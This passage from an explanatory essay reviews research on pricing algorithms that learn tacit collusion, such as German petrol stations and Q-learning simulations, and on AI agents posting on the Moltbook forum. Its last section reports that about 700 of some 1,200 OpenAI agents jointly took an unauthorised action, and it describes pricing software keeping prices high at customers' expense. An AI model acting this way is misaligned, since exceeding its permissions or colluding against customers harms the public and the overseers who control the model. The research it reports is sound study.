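|---|---|
| All adopters | +0.8 cents per litre (about 9%) |
| Adopters with no competitor in their postcode | no significant change |
| Adopters with a competitor in their postcode | +0.9 cents |
| Two-station markets where one adopted | no change |
| Two-station markets where both adopted | +3.2 cents (about 38%) |

Margins did not rise for local monopolists, as they should have if the software only forecast demand better. This also makes it less likely that adopting brands just raised prices everywhere at the same time. The direction of the effect in two-station markets is more certain than its size, which Assad and colleagues put at 28% in an earlier working paper. In the published version, they add that margins in three-station markets rose only if all three stations adopted the software.

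Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. Each station also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A cut that the rival matches at once wins few customers. Quick detection similarly made cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated public goods game. Assad and colleagues infer that the software learned that undercutting is unprofitable. A programmed price-matching rule could produce the same behaviour, although learning explains the delay more easily.

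These findings do not show that any station broke the law. Assad and colleagues know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved, and note that algorithms might weaken competition without a conspiracy. Competition law generally prohibits collusion only when there is an agreement, so the stations may have complied with the law while charging cartel prices.

### Punishment or poor exploration

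Their interpretation draws on simulations in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The simulated firms used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. This is closer to the temporary punishments discussed earlier than to a grim trigger. The result also held with different numbers of firms, with unequal costs or demand, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

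But high prices can also arise without punishment. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues cite Abada and Lambin (2023), who argue that some apparent collusion reflects imperfect exploration, meaning the algorithms have not tried the alternatives properly. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one, while a seller that undercuts alone earns 12. One seller's algorithm happens to try the low price only when its rival's price is also low. It records 6 for the low price and later 10 for the high one, then stops experimenting. If the other algorithm does the same, both prices stay high, although either seller could earn 12 by undercutting and neither would retaliate.

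Forcing one algorithm to cut its price and observing how the other responds can help show whether punishment or a failure to explore keeps prices high. Calvano and colleagues observed punishment, which counts against the simplest version of the objection, at least for their algorithms. The German stations' quick responses to price cuts also look more like retaliation than like a failure to explore. The difference matters because better exploration would correct a mistake but might leave an arrangement based on punishment intact.

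### Shared software and unequal speed

Competitors that use the same provider may not need to learn to punish each other. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) studies electricity markets in which battery operators leave their bidding to outside firms. It argues that a provider with several competing clients turns common information into correlated bids. It also cites work by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) on rental housing, where a common pricing algorithm took account of competitors' profits. In the earlier notation, such an algorithm acts as if each landlord had a positive λ towards the others, and this concern for the group comes at the tenants' expense. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* still describes direct evidence on algorithms and collusion as scarce.

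Prices can also rise when only some sellers have fast software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study by Brown and MacKay in which unequal pricing technology raised prices for all sellers, and one by Musolff that found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. In Brown and MacKay's model, prices can rise without collusion because firms choose algorithms that respond to each other instead of choosing prices directly. Their result may therefore not contradict the German one, where a single adopter changed nothing, although it seems to. A price increase after adoption is weak evidence of collusion unless researchers also know how the sellers react to each other.

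The effect also depends on whether people override the software. In a laboratory experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found only limited evidence that pricing algorithms promoted collusion when participants could choose whether to adopt them. Participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. The paper suggests that this result may understate the risk, because firms that expect the software to be profitable would adopt it more often.

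### Objections on a forum for agents

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Its agents post, comment and vote in themed communities, much as people do on Reddit. They run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that prompts a language-model agent at intervals to read the forum and decide whether to post.

An early study, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026), reported that agents warned each other about risky instructions. Posts containing instructions drew a larger share of cautionary replies than other posts did. However, the study used keywords to identify both the instructions and the cautionary replies. A post counted as an instruction if it contained words such as "use", "run" or "should", and a reply counted as norm enforcement if it contained words such as "unsafe" or "risky". By this standard, 18.4% of posts gave instructions, but the keywords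 do not show that any of them broke a norm.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case. On 9 February, 96% of new posts were commands to create or trade a digital token. Over the month, such posts appeared in 47 of 160 communities whose descriptions had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. The researchers could identify these posts reliably because each contained a machine-readable code. They then collected 886 ordinary-language posts about the token posts from the 160 communities, and classed 217 as strong complaints, 88 as mild complaints and 581 as neutral. Some of the complaints came from communities that had received no token posts.

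A complaint is a sanction only if it harms the offender in some way. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents hardly ever used downvotes and found no evidence that they enforced community norms. These results are compatible with agents objecting in words, if they rarely do anything that lowers an offender's standing.

Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?*, studied whether commenters respond to objections. They searched replies in five Moltbook communities and five Reddit communities on similar topics for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong". They used Reddit comments from 2018 to 2021 to limit text written by language models. The challenged commenter returned in 1.2% of cases on Moltbook and 40.9% on Reddit. The commenter returned and offered a real correction or clarification in a continuing exchange in only 0.4% of cases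 on Moltbook (4 of 1,005), compared with 34.4% on Reddit.

The phrase list was less reliable on Moltbook, where a language-model judge accepted 22% of the matches as real challenges, compared with 66% on Reddit. Challenges on Reddit were about 33 times as likely as those on Moltbook to get any reply before correcting for this difference, and about 11 times as likely after.

Much of the remaining gap may come from the platform's design. Zhang and colleagues tested four models outside Moltbook, with and without showing them the challenge. GPT-5.4 responded with phrases typical of a correction or clarification in about 41% of cases when shown the challenge and 8% when not. Showing it a comment of the same length and topic that contained no challenge made almost no difference, so the model was responding to the disagreement. Moltbook authors also rarely returned after ordinary replies, so their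 silence was not specific to criticism.

Some agents may have been following instructions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes a rule file with an instruction for a Moltbook agent to disengage if another agent challenges it. An agent following this file would ignore the group's objections and keep to its operator's rule.

### How far people steered the agents

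Manik and Wang assumed that agents had written everything on the forum. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Security researchers traced a claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and journalists found that people could post as any agent.

Li tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. The other 82% of accounts had too few posts to classify.

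These percentages are rough, because an agent can post irregularly without human help. If an agent visits every four hours and posts with probability q each time, the ratio is √(1 − q), which falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than 75% of its visits. An agent that posts on half its visits has a ratio of 0.71 and counts as unclear. The autonomous group may also include simple scripts, since its accounts posted a median of 11.3 times a day, while an agent that waits at least four hours between visits can visit at most six times a day.

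Li did not know the true status of any account, and used a 44-hour shutdown as a check. Operators had to log their agents in again afterwards, and 87.7% of accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits with closely supervised agents returning first. But Li also reports an unusually high share of accounts with regular timing over the first few days, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people did, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation.

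Timing would also not reveal the steering people do in advance. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes configuration files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), users described setting their agents' material, direction and constraints rather than controlling individual posts. A complaint about spam could therefore come from an owner's instructions, the model's training or expectations that the agents developed together, and only the last would be the group's own norm.

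### Objectives, comparisons and missing cases

Agents can also cooperate against their operator's rules. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised action in July 2026. Investigators with access to a company's logs can sometimes read an agent's written reasoning, but they still have to infer its learned objective. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Economists who study petrol prices have no such logs. They assume that pricing software pursues each station's profit, but a provider with several clients in one town might give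 weight to all their profits.

Field studies also seldom have a control group. Assad and colleagues came close, because they could compare duopolies to monopolies, and markets with one adopter to markets with two. Reddit is a much weaker comparison for Moltbook, since it differs in layout and age as well as members. Researchers could switch fines on and off in a simulated market and leave everything else unchanged, but they cannot do this to a country's petrol stations.

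Known incidents are not a random sample either, because someone has to notice a violation and choose to publish it. Ten known cases of agents breaking a rule together would mean a rate of at least one in 20 if companies ran 200 groups of agents, but the rate could be as low as one in 100,000 if they ran a million. It could also be much higher than that if most violations went unnoticed. The petrol study largely avoids this problem because it covers every station, but it was possible only because Germany requires stations to report their prices.
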